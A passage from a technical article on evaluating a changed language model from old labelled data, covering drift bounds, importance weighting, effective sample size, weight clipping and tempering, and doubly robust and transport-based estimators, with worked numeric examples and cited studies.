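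*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) instead analyses how coverage improves when training collects new comparisons from the current policy. It measures success by how close the learned policy comes to the ideal one, on the grounds that a high reward can hide problems such as a collapse in variety.

### Ceilings, not forecasts

These bounds limit how wrong an old average can be, but they don't predict the size or direction of the actual error. In the earlier three-response example, policy A was 0.20 nats from the reference model and policy B was 0.74, so Pinsker's ceilings are 0.31 and 0.61. Average quality rose by 0.25 under policy A and fell by 0.415 under policy B, but an evaluator couldn't tell from the KL divergences which policy had improved. A ceiling near 1 doesn't mean that quality has changed, as the 8-bit copy of Qwen3 shows. A low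 ceiling is useful evidence that an old average still holds, except when that average measures failures much rarer than the ceiling. If the ceiling is high, the evaluator needs other evidence.

The bounds also apply only to the average of a fixed score over responses, so they do not cover ranking accuracy. When π changes, the stored pairs and their labels stay the same, but ranking accuracy changes because the model's likelihoods do. Even if π and μ are identical, which makes the old average score exactly right, the model may rank fewer than half of the stored pairs correctly, so even the strictest limit on drift does not make ranking accuracy an estimate of quality.

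Training logs usually record the policy's distance from π_ref, not from μ. By the triangle inequality, TV(π, μ) is at most TV(π, π_ref) + TV(π_ref, μ). A divergence of 0.02 nats from the reference model keeps the first term at or below 0.10, but the second can still be close to 1 when other models generated the stored responses, as with Instella.

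## Can importance weighting correct for the drift?

An evaluator who knows both models' likelihoods for the stored responses can do more than bound the error, by counting each response more or less heavily according to how often the new model would write it. The formula comes from multiplying and dividing by μ(y|x):

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,g(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_x\sum_y \mu(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,g(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\mu}\big[w(x,y)\,g(x,y)\big]$$

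The importance-weighted estimate is the average of w(x, y)g(x, y) over the n stored responses. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the datasets μ could have produced equals V(π).

In the fabrication example, careful answers fall from 95% of responses to 50%, so their weight is 0.50/0.95, or 0.53. Fabrications rise from 5% to 50%, so their weight is 10. The weighted average is 0.95 × 0.53 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 10 × 0.2 = 0.5. This matches the new model's true score and uses only labels on the old model's answers.

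Importance weighting needs likelihoods that match how the responses were sampled, including the temperature and any rule for discarding unlikely tokens. These likelihoods are often unavailable for closed models. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) treats the behaviour policy as unknown and simulates the new agent's interactions instead of estimating weights. Importance weighting also needs an individual score for each stored response, which a preference pair doesn't provide.

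The last condition is overlap, which requires μ to give some probability to every response that π can write, or at least to every one with a nonzero score. Sampling rules that discard unlikely tokens break this condition. When it holds, the expected weight is 1, so the evaluator can check for missing probability by averaging the logged weights. Suppose a log for the earlier three-response example contains y₁ and y₂ in equal numbers but never y₃. The average weight is 0.8 for policy A and 0.04 for policy B, so the log misses 20% of A's probability and 96% of B's. This check doesn't measure how good the missing responses are.

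### Ranking accuracy is a different calculation

Ranking accuracy also combines likelihoods with old labels, but it gives every pair the same weight and uses the likelihoods to determine the pair's score. Importance weighting instead uses the likelihoods to weight each response's score, which comes from the judge. Policies A and B therefore have the same ranking accuracy on the stored pair, although their importance-weighted values, calculated using responses from the reference model, are 0.70 and 0.035.

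Importance weighting could make the pairs match the distribution of pairs sampled from π. The weighted metric would then estimate ranking accuracy on π's own responses, but ranking accuracy is still the wrong quantity.

A win rate is the right quantity, and stored pairs can in principle provide one. Suppose μ wrote both responses in each pair independently, and an evaluator wants to know how often a new policy π₁ beats another new policy π₂. The pair must then stand for one response from each:

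$$\mathrm{WinRate}(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y,y'\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi_1(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_2(y'\mid x)}{\mu(y'\mid x)}\;P(y\succ y'\mid x)\right]$$

Each pair's weight is therefore the product of two weights, and it is large only if both responses are likely under the policies they represent. If the opponent is the model that wrote y′, the second weight is 1. The formula also fails if someone selected the pairs, for example by keeping the best and worst of five samples, because the chance of a pair entering the dataset is then no longer the product of its two likelihoods.

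*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also weights stored pairs by the ratio of their joint probabilities, to retrain a reward model without new labels as the policy changes.

### Weights multiply over tokens

A response's probability is a product over its tokens, so its weight is too:

$$w(x,y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

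Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *VESPO* that the variance of the weight grows exponentially with the length of the response. Suppose the squared ratio at each token averages 1 + v under μ, whatever came before. The squared weight of a response of T tokens then averages (1 + v)^T, which is over 300 million when v = 0.04 and T = 500.

Longer responses don't necessarily increase the variance of the importance weights. If two models differ only in whether they begin with a refusal, the probability ratios for later tokens are all 1, so the variance stops growing. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, analyse two ways of generating random paths across a grid. On a 1,000 × 1,000 grid, each path has 2,000 steps, but the divergence between the two path distributions is only about 2.6 nats.

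The *effective sample size* measures how much information survives the weighting:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \;\approx\; \frac{n}{1+\chi^2(\pi\|\mu)}$$

It equals n when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single response dominates. The approximation on the right holds for large samples. In the fabrication example 1 + χ² is 5.3, so 5,000 stored responses are worth about 950 fresh ones. Under the lognormal model, the effective sample size is n·e^(−2KL):

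| KL(π‖μ) (nats) | Effective size of 5,000 stored responses | Stored responses needed for an effective size of 100 | exp(KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 677 | 740 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 92 | 5,500 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 2.2 million | 148 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 49 billion | 22,000 |

Each additional nat of divergence multiplies the number of responses needed by about 7.4. For a win rate between two new policies, the relevant row is the one for the sum of their divergences from μ. If each policy is 1 nat from μ, 5,000 pairs have an effective sample size of 92. Real weights can also have heavier tails than the lognormal model, as Li and colleagues found for single tokens.

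Weighting can make an estimate worse. An unweighted average over responses from the 8-bit copy of Qwen3 would probably have been nearly right for the original, but at 8.9 nats, a weighted average of 5,000 of those responses would have had an effective sample size of about 0.0001.

### Two answers to how much data is enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that roughly exp(KL(π‖μ)) samples are necessary and sufficient for importance sampling when the log-weights under π stay close to their average. At 5 nats, that is about 150 responses, instead of the millions in the third column.

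The two figures differ because they measure error differently. Effective sample size is based on the variance, an average of squared errors that a few enormous weights can dominate. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider the average absolute error and the probability of a large error. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) describes an extreme case in which the mean squared error is infinite but the average absolute error may be moderate.

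In the lognormal model at 5 nats, a typical response from π has a log-weight of about 5, or a weight of about 150. Such responses are therefore about 150 times rarer in the log than in π's own output, which is where the exp(KL) rule comes from. The variance depends mostly on responses with log-weights near 15, or weights of about 3 million. Fewer than one in a thousand of π's own responses have weights that large, so leaving them out barely changes the average score, but if one does appear in the log, it largely determines the estimate.

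Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate the gap with coin tosses. Suppose the log contains sequences of 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the target is a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The required sample size is about 3,700 sequences under the exp(KL) rule and 2.8 million under the variance-based calculation.

The exp(KL) rule is only approximate, because the sample must also be large enough to allow for variation in the log-weights. Their standard deviation in the lognormal model is √(2KL), or 3.2 at 5 nats, and allowing for one standard deviation raises the required sample size from 150 to about 3,500. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for large samples. For the average weight, which should be 1, the condition is that the weight of a response drawn from π must be negligible compared with n.

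This suggests a test in which the evaluator samples some responses from π and computes their weights without labelling them. In the lognormal model, the share of π's responses with a weight above 5,000 is 0.06% at 2 nats, 13% at 5 nats and 63% at 10 nats. At 5 nats, a log of 5,000 responses is therefore more useful than its effective size of 0.2 suggests, but it poorly represents at least an eighth of the new model's responses. Both rules exclude weighting at the largest divergences, such as the 45 nats that Song and colleagues measured after DPO, where exp(KL) is about 3 × 10¹⁹.

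An effective sample size computed from the log alone can never fall below 1, and it can look perfect when the estimate is badly wrong. Chatterjee and Diaconis describe such a case. Suppose μ chooses uniformly among a million responses, while π writes one of them half the time and spreads the rest of its probability evenly. A log of 5,000 responses will miss the favoured one 99.5% of the time. Every observed weight is then one half, so the computed effective size is a perfect 5,000, even though the log is missing the response that makes up half of the new model's output. The average weight would reveal the problem, because it is 0.5 when it should be close to 1.

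They used this case as a counterexample to their own proposed diagnostic, the largest weight's share of the total, though they still expect it to work in many natural problems. They are more critical of the estimated variance. In the coin example, it stayed fairly small in samples of up to a million and misrepresented the actual error.

Estimating the rate of rare failures takes even more data. For a small relative error, the relevant divergence is KL(π_A‖μ), where π_A is the distribution of the new model's failures. Beh and colleagues show that the exponential of this divergence is at least 1/μ(A), where μ(A) is the old model's failure rate. If the old model fails once in a million responses, the dataset must contain at least about a million of them. Even if the new model fails one time in ten, 5,000 old responses will almost always contain no failures, so the estimated failure rate will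 be zero however they are weighted.

### What the repaired weights estimate

The usual repairs make the weights less extreme but estimate something slightly different. *Self-normalising* divides the weighted sum of scores by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This keeps the estimate within the range of the observed scores, whereas the plain estimate can exceed 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also stops the standard error from depending on where zero lies on the scale. With 100 responses in the fabrication example, the plain estimate has a standard error of 0.034 and the self-normalised one 0.069, so normalising makes the estimate less precise here. But if the judge scores error instead of quality, giving 0.2 to careful answers and 0.8 to fabrications, the plain estimate's standard error rises to 0.17 while the self-normalised one's stays at 0.069.

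Self-normalising biases estimates from small samples and can hide missing coverage. In the log that contains only y₁ and y₂, policies A and B both get an estimate of 0.875, although their true values are 0.70 and 0.035. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes the only sign that the log lacks most of B's responses. More generally, Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that if the sample is much smaller than exp(KL), the self-normalised estimate of the share of π's responses with comparatively low weights will almost certainly be 100%, even when the true share is near zero.

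*Clipping* replaces any weight above a limit c with c. This limits the variance but undercounts the responses that the new model has become much more likely to write. *Tempering* raises every weight to a power α between 0 and 1. Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues (2026), in *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)*, choose the largest α that keeps the effective sample size above a target.

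Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a training method from the team behind the Qwen models, uses *length-normalised* weights, w^(1/|y|), where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. Zheng, Liu and colleagues argue in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) that without this normalisation, changes at a few tokens could make the weight fluctuate dramatically, and responses of different lengths would need different clipping limits.

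Shen and colleagues show that any change to the weights of whole responses amounts to evaluating a different policy. The table applies this to the fabrication example, assuming unlimited data, self-normalised weights and answers of 100 tokens:

| Weight | Careful answer | Fabrication | Fabrication rate of the policy it evaluates | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 5% | 0.77 |
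| Full weight, w | 0.53 | 10 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Clipped at 5 | 0.53 | 5 | 33% | 0.60 |
| Tempered, α = 0.5 | 0.73 | 3.2 | 19% | 0.69 |
| Length-normalised | 0.99 | 1.02 | 5.1% | 0.77 |

Only the full weight gives the right answer. The other weights give an estimate between the new model's score and the old one's, so they understate any change in quality, and more data won't fix this. Tempering at least makes the compromise explicit. In the lognormal model at 10 nats, 5,000 responses have an effective sample size of 100 when α is 0.44. The estimate then describes a policy about 2 nats from the old model and 3 nats from the new one.

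Length normalisation removes almost all of the correction, and it removes more from longer responses. If the log-ratio averages 0.01 per token, the true weight is 1.6 for a 50-token response and 148 for a 500-token one, but GSPO gives both a weight of 1.01. Shen and colleagues prove that the implied policy approaches μ as responses get longer. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the clipping range was about 0.9997 to 1.0004. Such a narrow range may suit a training method meant to exclude responses far from the current policy, but an evaluator using these weights would get nearly the old average back.

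*Token-level* weights avoid the product by giving each token its own ratio. This is possible in training because the gradient, which determines how each update changes the model, is a sum over tokens. Zheng and colleagues object that a single sampled token can't correct a whole next-token distribution. This seems too strong, since a whole-response weight also relies on one or a few samples per prompt and works by averaging over many prompts. Shen and colleagues object more precisely that token-level weights are a first-order approximation that ignores how a change at one token affects the importance of the others. The weights correct the choice of the next token, but the text before it still follows the old model's distribution.

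Evaluation has a further difficulty because the judge scores the whole response, not each token. One could approximate the response's weight by summing each ratio's difference from 1 and adding 1. If all 500 ratios are 1.01, this gives 6, but the true weight is 145.

### Evidence from off-policy training

Most of the recent evidence on how these weights behave comes from reinforcement learning. Developers often generate responses with a slightly outdated copy of the model, because waiting for the newest version leaves hardware idle. They then use importance weights to correct the gradients. None of these experiments tests whether the weights accurately estimate a model's quality, but the weights are the same ratios that such an estimate would use.

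In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on 17,000 mathematics problems and clipped the importance weights at 5. In conventional training, the model takes several update steps on each set of generated responses. With 16 steps per set, the effective sample size fell as training went on. It fell more with 32, and training diverged with 64.

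In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on responses from a copy 10 steps out of date. The effective sample size collapsed first, and shortly afterwards the divergence between the model and the copy jumped and accuracy dropped sharply. This happened even though they clipped whole-response weights at 8, the setting that had delayed collapse longest among the clipping and masking methods they tried. Their own method reduces the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and adjusts the reward baseline to reduce variance. Training with this method stayed stable with a copy 128 steps out of date. Reducing the learning rate can't help an evaluator, who isn't training the model and still has to report an estimate when the effective sample size is low.

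A weight can work well in training but very poorly in evaluation. Shen and colleagues replace w with w²·exp(3(1 − w)) for responses that score above average. This function peaks near 1 and falls almost to zero for large weights. When they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with each batch of generated responses split into 64 successive updates, their method averaged 61.8% on four mathematics benchmarks, against 48.6% for GRPO, a common method with token-level weights, and 47.6% for GSPO. In the fabrication example, though, the same function would give careful answers a weight of 1.15 and fabrications a weight of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The estimated score would be 0.80, higher than the old model's 0.77, because the function discards the behaviour that has become more common. Training can ignore some outdated responses because it will soon generate new ones.

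These experiments also involve less drift than many evaluations would. They compare copies of one model that are at most 128 updates apart, whereas an evaluator's labels may come from an earlier generation of models or from another developer's models.

### A test on logged preferences

*Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) applies importance weighting directly to preference data. An old policy produces K responses to each prompt, and people rank them. The aim is to predict a new policy's performance without collecting more rankings.

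They define a policy's value as the probability that the response it lists first is also people's top choice among the K. With pairs (K = 2), the policy puts the preferred response first with probability π(y⁺|x)/(π(y⁺|x) + π(y⁻|x)). One of their estimators, SetIPS, averages this probability over the stored pairs, weighting each pair by how much more often the new policy would produce it. The result is a smoothed ranking accuracy that corrects for drift in the data distribution, but it is still not a win rate against an opponent. A policy that writes two equally dangerous answers scores 0.5, the same as one that writes two equally good ones.

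Their simpler weighted estimator, IPS, gives each list a weight that depends on the order of its responses. SetIPS ignores the order, which reduces variance. They also test the direct method, which uses a reward model fitted to the rankings, and two doubly robust estimators that combine this model with weighted corrections.

The synthetic tests had seven possible responses per prompt and 3,000 logged interactions by default. When the reward model had the right form, the doubly robust estimators were the most accurate. With enough noise in the reward model's inputs, the direct method became less accurate than the weighted estimators.

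Their test with language models used 500 prompts from the Nectar dataset, each with seven responses from various popular models. They treated Phi-3 as the old policy and evaluated mixtures of Phi-3 and Llama 3, up to pure Llama 3. SetIPS was the most accurate for lists of more than two responses, and IPS was the least accurate for every list length. For pairs, the direct method did well because the two best responses were so evenly matched on most prompts that a constant guess of 0.5 was close to correct.

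The experiment avoids the main difficulty with real language models. Bhargava and colleagues rescaled each model's likelihoods so that the seven candidates' probabilities summed to 1, which guarantees overlap and keeps the number of possible lists small. When K is 7, both policies must list every candidate, so every SetIPS weight is exactly 1 and the data need no correction. A deployed model can write responses outside any such list, and each weight is a product over all the response's tokens. The results show that the estimators can work when a policy chooses from a few candidates, but they don't test the long, open-ended responses for which the weights become unmanageable.

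## Do doubly robust estimators do better?

Importance weighting relies entirely on the old model's labelled responses. An evaluator who can run the new model can also easily sample fresh responses and have a judge model score them. Trusted labels are scarcer and usually exist only for the old model's responses. A doubly robust estimator combines the judge's scores on the new responses with an estimate of the judge's error from the old labels.

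### Three estimates from the same data

Suppose the new model π writes N responses ỹ_j, which a judge ĝ scores. The old model μ wrote n responses y_i, which both the judge and a trusted rater g* have scored. The *direct method* averages the judge's scores on the new responses:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DM}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat g(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j)$$

This average is over the right distribution and needs no likelihoods from either model. But it includes the judge's average error on the new responses, and scoring more responses doesn't remove that error.

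*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses the labels to correct for that error:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{PPI}} = \hat V_{\mathrm{DM}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[g^*(x_i,y_i)-\hat g(x_i,y_i)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the *residual*, the trusted rater's score minus the judge's. If the labelled responses come from the model under evaluation, PPI is unbiased even if the judge is bad, and a good judge reduces the number of labels needed. For example, if the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the residuals 0.1, estimating the average residual takes a ninth as many labels as estimating the average score to the same precision.

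Xiang and colleagues show that when the labels are for an older model's responses, PPI has a bias equal to the difference between the judge's average residuals on the two models' responses. The bias is zero if the judge scores both models 0.1 too high on average, but not if it overscores only the new one.

The *doubly robust estimator* gives each residual the importance weight of its response:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}} = \hat V_{\mathrm{DM}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat w(x_i,y_i)\,\big[g^*(x_i,y_i)-\hat g(x_i,y_i)\big]$$

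Here ŵ is the evaluator's estimate of the true weight w = π(y|x)/μ(y|x). The estimator reduces to the direct method if every ŵ is 0, to PPI if every ŵ is 1, and to importance weighting if the judge scores everything 0.

### One correct part is enough

The true value is the judge's average score on the new model's responses plus the average residual on those responses. With the true weights, the old responses can supply the second part:

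$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat g] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g^*-\hat g] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat g] + \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[w\,(g^*-\hat g)\big]$$

The doubly robust estimate has the same form with ŵ in place of w. If the evaluator settled on the weights and the judge without using these labels, subtracting one expression from the other gives the bias:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}] - V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(\hat w - w)(g^*-\hat g)\big]$$

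The bias is zero if either the weights or the judge is right, because correct weights make the first factor zero for every response and a correct judge does the same for the second. This is why the estimator is called "doubly robust".

When the importance weights and the judge are both wrong, the bias of a doubly robust estimator is at most the product of their root-mean-square errors. If each error is 0.1, the bias is at most 0.01, so fairly good weights and a fairly good judge give a better estimate together than either would alone. But errors in the weights can be far larger than 1, and multiplying the judge's error by them can then make it worse.

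In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for preference pairs, where the aim is to estimate how often a new policy beats the reference model. They checked it on generated film reviews, using a new policy whose true win rate was 68.1%. They made the preference model wrong by replacing its predictions with random numbers, and made the weights wrong by computing them from a model without the fine-tuning. When both were wrong, the error stayed large and barely improved after 800 pairs. The error was much smaller when either one was correct, and close to zero at 1,500 pairs when both were. Their proof assumes that the weights have an upper limit, but this limit can be enormous for long responses.

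The same paper turns the estimator into a training objective, DRPO, which clips the weights for stability. On TL;DR summaries, DRPO beat ordinary DPO, PPO (a reinforcement learning method) and seven variants of DPO. On Anthropic's chat data, it did about as well as the variants designed for noisy labels.

### Right on average, far off in any one sample

Suppose a model can give plain, vague or flattering answers. The old model almost never flatters, the new one usually does, and the judge scores flattering answers too highly.

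| | Plain | Vague | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, μ | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| New model, π | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| True quality | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Judge's score | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Weight, π/μ | 0.14 | 0.34 | 80 |

The new model's true value is 0.26, but the direct method gives 0.82. PPI gives 0.813, because only 1% of the labels are on responses the judge misscores. The doubly robust estimator weights those labels by 80, so its correction is 0.01 × 80 × (0.2 − 0.9), or −0.56, which brings the estimate to 0.26 on average.

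With only 50 labels, however, it is never close. The table assumes the evaluator has plenty of new responses, so the only uncertainty comes from the labels. It also includes importance weighting without a judge, and a version of the doubly robust estimator that divides by the sum of the weights.

| Flattering answers among the 50 | Probability | Doubly robust | Doubly robust, self-normalised | Importance weighting |
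|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 31% | −0.30 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 8% | −1.42 | 0.16 | 0.74 |

In 60% of samples, no label reveals the judge's error, so the estimate stays at 0.82. A single flattering answer lowers the estimate by 1.12 and makes it negative, even though the score must be between 0 and 1. Xiang and colleagues prove more generally that when almost all the logged weights are close to zero, the doubly robust estimate is nearly the same as the direct one, and rare, enormous weights make its variance large.

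In this example, adding the judge makes the weighted estimate less precise. The standard error is 0.79 for the doubly robust estimate and 0.22 for importance weighting alone. A weight of 80 multiplies the residual in the doubly robust estimate and the true score in importance weighting, and for flattering answers the residual (−0.7) is larger in magnitude than the score (0.2). A doubly robust estimator reduces the variance only if the judge is reasonably accurate on the heavily weighted responses, which are the ones the old model rarely wrote.

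Self-normalising prevents the negative values but can't help when the sample contains no flattering answers. In that case, the average logged weight would be 0.2 instead of 1, which would be a warning, but it wouldn't show whether the judge is wrong about the missing answers.

Clipping the weights brings back the judge's error. With a limit of 5, the average estimate is 0.785, hardly better than the direct method's 0.82. Overestimating the weights can also make the estimate less accurate. Using a weight of 200 instead of 80 for flattering answers would give an average estimate of −0.58, which is further from the truth than the direct method's.

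### A comparison on five policies

Bhargava and colleagues tested doubly robust estimators on prompts with only seven possible responses each. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025; revised 2026) compared 13 estimators on open-ended answers to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models.

The logged responses came from Llama 3.3 70B. The five policies to rank were that model, a copy that differed only in its random seed, the same model with another system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy that deliberately gave confusing, unhelpful answers. GPT-5 scored every response, and its average scores served as the ground truth. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, which cost about a sixteenth as much as GPT-5.

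The judge's scores may not be on the same scale as GPT-5's, so Landesberg and Narayan calibrated them. They fitted the non-decreasing curve that best predicts GPT-5's score from the judge's, using a sample of responses that both models had scored. Another version of the calibration also used response length. They ran each estimator 1,250 times, varying the number of prompts from 500 to about 5,000 and the share with GPT-5 labels from 5% to 100%. *Pairwise ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs of policies that an estimator puts in the right order, averaged over these runs.

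| Estimator | Pairwise ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| Self-normalised importance weighting | 38.3% |
| Importance weighting with stabilised weights | 47.1% |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 78.3% |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights, length included | 94.1% |
| Direct method, uncalibrated judge | 90.9% |
| Direct method, calibrated judge, length included | 94.4% |

Importance weighting ranked the policies worse than chance, even though four of the ten pairs include the deliberately unhelpful policy, which should be easy to rank last. Scoring new responses with the cheap judge gave a ranking accuracy of 90.9%. Calibration raised ranking accuracy by a few points, mostly by accounting for length, but it improved the scores themselves much more, cutting the direct method's typical error from 0.083 to 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 5,000 prompts and GPT-5 labels for 5% of them, ranking accuracy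 was 99% and the cost was about $4, compared with $55 for scoring everything with GPT-5.

Because GPT-5 isn't a human rater, the experiment shows how well a cheap model's scores can replace an expensive model's, not how well they match people's opinions. The same company developed GPT-5 and the judge, and if both models have the same bias, that bias counts as accuracy in the results.

Landesberg and Narayan expected the doubly robust estimator to do best, and they conclude that weighting contributed noise instead of information. But their comparison is a weak test of the correction itself. The residual in their doubly robust formula is the difference between two fits of the calibrated judge, one using all the labels and the other leaving some out, rather than the difference between GPT-5's score and the judge's. This residual can be tiny even where the judge is badly wrong. The estimator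 is therefore almost certain to match the direct method when the weights are stabilised, and raw weights mostly amplify noise. The result shows that poor weights can make a good direct estimate worse, but it doesn't show whether properly weighted labels could correct a bad one.

### Why a high effective sample size misled

The raw weights had an effective sample size of less than 1% for the three policies that differed from the logging model. For the copy of the logging model it was 26%, although it should have been near 100% because identical models should give equal likelihoods. Landesberg and Narayan computed the likelihoods by sending the stored text back through a commercial service, and they suspect that it split the text into tokens and scored them inconsistently. They could not separate the effect of these inconsistencies from that of real differences between the policies.

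They then stabilised the weights by replacing them with step functions of the judge's score. They fitted one function that never falls as the score rises and one that never rises, then mixed the candidates to minimise the estimate's variance. The effective sample size rose to between 82% and 99%, but the rankings were still no better than chance.

Effective sample size measures only how even the weights are. Setting every weight to 1 would give 100%, but the estimate for every policy would then be the old model's average. Stabilised weights are close to this extreme. For the unhelpful policy, the effective sample size after stabilising was 84.6%, so the weights had a standard deviation of 0.43. If the old model averages about 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, weights with that standard deviation can lower the estimate by at most 0.18, to 0.57, but the policy's true average was at most 0.48.

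This also explains why stabilising the weights reduced the typical error for the other policies from 0.160 to 0.025, almost as low as the direct method's. These policies were probably so similar in quality that the old model's average was a decent estimate for all of them, but an estimate that is the same for every policy can't rank them.

To detect missing coverage, Landesberg and Narayan propose a diagnostic called *target-typicality coverage* (TTC). They first measure how unlikely each of the new model's own responses is under that model, using the average negative log-likelihood per token, and find the value that 90% of them fall below. TTC is the share of logged responses that also fall below this value when the new model scores them. It was 80% for the copy, 49% for the model with another system prompt, 26% for the unhelpful policy and 19% for the larger Llama. They recommend against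 relying on logged data when TTC is below 70%.

They connect the diagnostic to a lower limit on the standard error of importance weighting:

$$\mathrm{SE} \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2_T}$$

Here T is the set of responses below the cut-off, α is the new model's probability of producing a response in T (0.9 by design), and β is the old model's, which TTC estimates. The last factor measures how differently the two models distribute their probability within T, and σ is the smallest standard deviation that repeated labels of the same response would have.

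According to Landesberg and Narayan, the limit is 24 to 61 times as high for the three changed policies as it would be without any mismatch. Little of this comes from low TTC: for the model with another system prompt, the whole factor is 60.5, but the coverage part is only 0.9/√0.49, or about 1.3. The rest comes from differences within T, which depend on the same unreliable likelihoods. The limit is also zero when a rater always gives a response the same score, although importance weighting can still be very noisy.

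A low TTC is therefore a useful warning, but a high TTC only means that the new model can easily predict the stored text. A short, generic answer can be easy to predict without resembling what the model usually writes.

A simulation with exact likelihoods shows that accurate weights would not have been enough. As responses grew from 25 to 400 tokens, TTC fell from over 80% to below 1% for medium and large differences between the policies. The error of importance weighting rose from about 0.02 to 0.5, while the error of the direct method stayed near 0.01. The score depended only on the first token, so the later tokens only added noise to the weights.

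### Distances instead of likelihoods

If likelihoods make poor weights, an evaluator could compare the responses' meanings instead. In OTROPE, Xiang and colleagues convert each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that similar texts have similar numbers. They then weight the labelled responses so that their embeddings match those of the new responses as closely as possible.

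The measure of closeness comes from *optimal transport*, the mathematics of moving material at the lowest total cost. Each of the N new responses has a share 1/N, which the method must assign to labelled responses. Assigning it to a more distant one costs more. If Γᵢⱼ is the share that goes from new response j to labelled response i, and cᵢⱼ is the distance between their embeddings, the method solves

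$$\min_{\Gamma\ge 0}\;\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}\,c_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i \Gamma_{ij}=\frac{1}{N},\qquad w_i=\sum_j\Gamma_{ij}$$

Nothing limits how much a labelled response can receive, so the cheapest solution assigns each new response to its nearest labelled neighbour. In practice, the group adds a smoothing term that spreads each share over several neighbours. OTROPE then corrects the direct method with the weighted residuals:

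$$\hat V_{\mathrm{OTROPE}} = \hat V_{\mathrm{DM}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big[g^*(x_i,y_i)-\hat g(x_i,y_i)\big]$$

The weights sum to 1, so a single label can't produce an absurd correction. In the flattery example, an embedding that separates the three kinds of answer would give an estimate of about 0.26 whenever the 50 labels include a flattering response. In the 60% of samples that don't include one, the flattering responses would have only plain and vague neighbours, whose residuals are zero, so the estimate would stay at 0.82.

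Xiang and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the data grow, under two main assumptions. The old model's embeddings must cover the region where the new model's embeddings lie, and the residual must depend only on the embedding and change gradually with it. If the residual changes by at most L per unit of distance, the error in the correction is at most L times the average distance the shares must be moved.

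The proven rate of convergence is slow. One term in the error shrinks as n^(−1/d₀), where n is the number of labels and d₀ is roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary. The group estimates d₀ at 24 for Chatbot Arena data, so halving this term could require 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as many labels.

OTROPE also has a kind of double robustness. If the judge is nearly right on every response, the estimate is good for any nonnegative weights that sum to 1. PPI's weights also meet these conditions, so this half of the guarantee gives OTROPE no advantage over PPI, and any improvement has to come from OTROPE's weights.

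### How well do the transport weights work?

In a simulation, Xiang and colleagues represented each response with five numbers and shifted the new model's responses by a distance τ from the old model's. The true average quality was about 2 + 2τ, but the judge's scores didn't depend on the response and averaged zero. The simulation used 1,000 labelled and 2,000 new responses, and the doubly robust estimator used the exact likelihoods. The divergences in the table are calculated from the simulation's normal distributions without the limits on their range.

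| Shift τ | Approximate KL(π‖μ), nats | Mean error, doubly robust | Mean error, PPI | Mean error, OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.96 | 2.03 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.42 | 4.01 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 18 | 8.23 | 5.99 | 2.88 |
| 5 | 50 | 11.45 | 9.46 | 6.21 |

At 2 nats the doubly robust estimator beats PPI, but by 8 nats it is worse. At 50 nats its correction has vanished and its error is the same as the direct method's. OTROPE is the most accurate throughout, though at the largest shift it still misses about half of the true value. The group also helped it by giving it an embedding that contained the one direction in which the responses had shifted and on which quality depended, which nobody could do for real text. In another simulation, where the responses became more or less spread out but kept the same average, PPI did slightly better than OTROPE.

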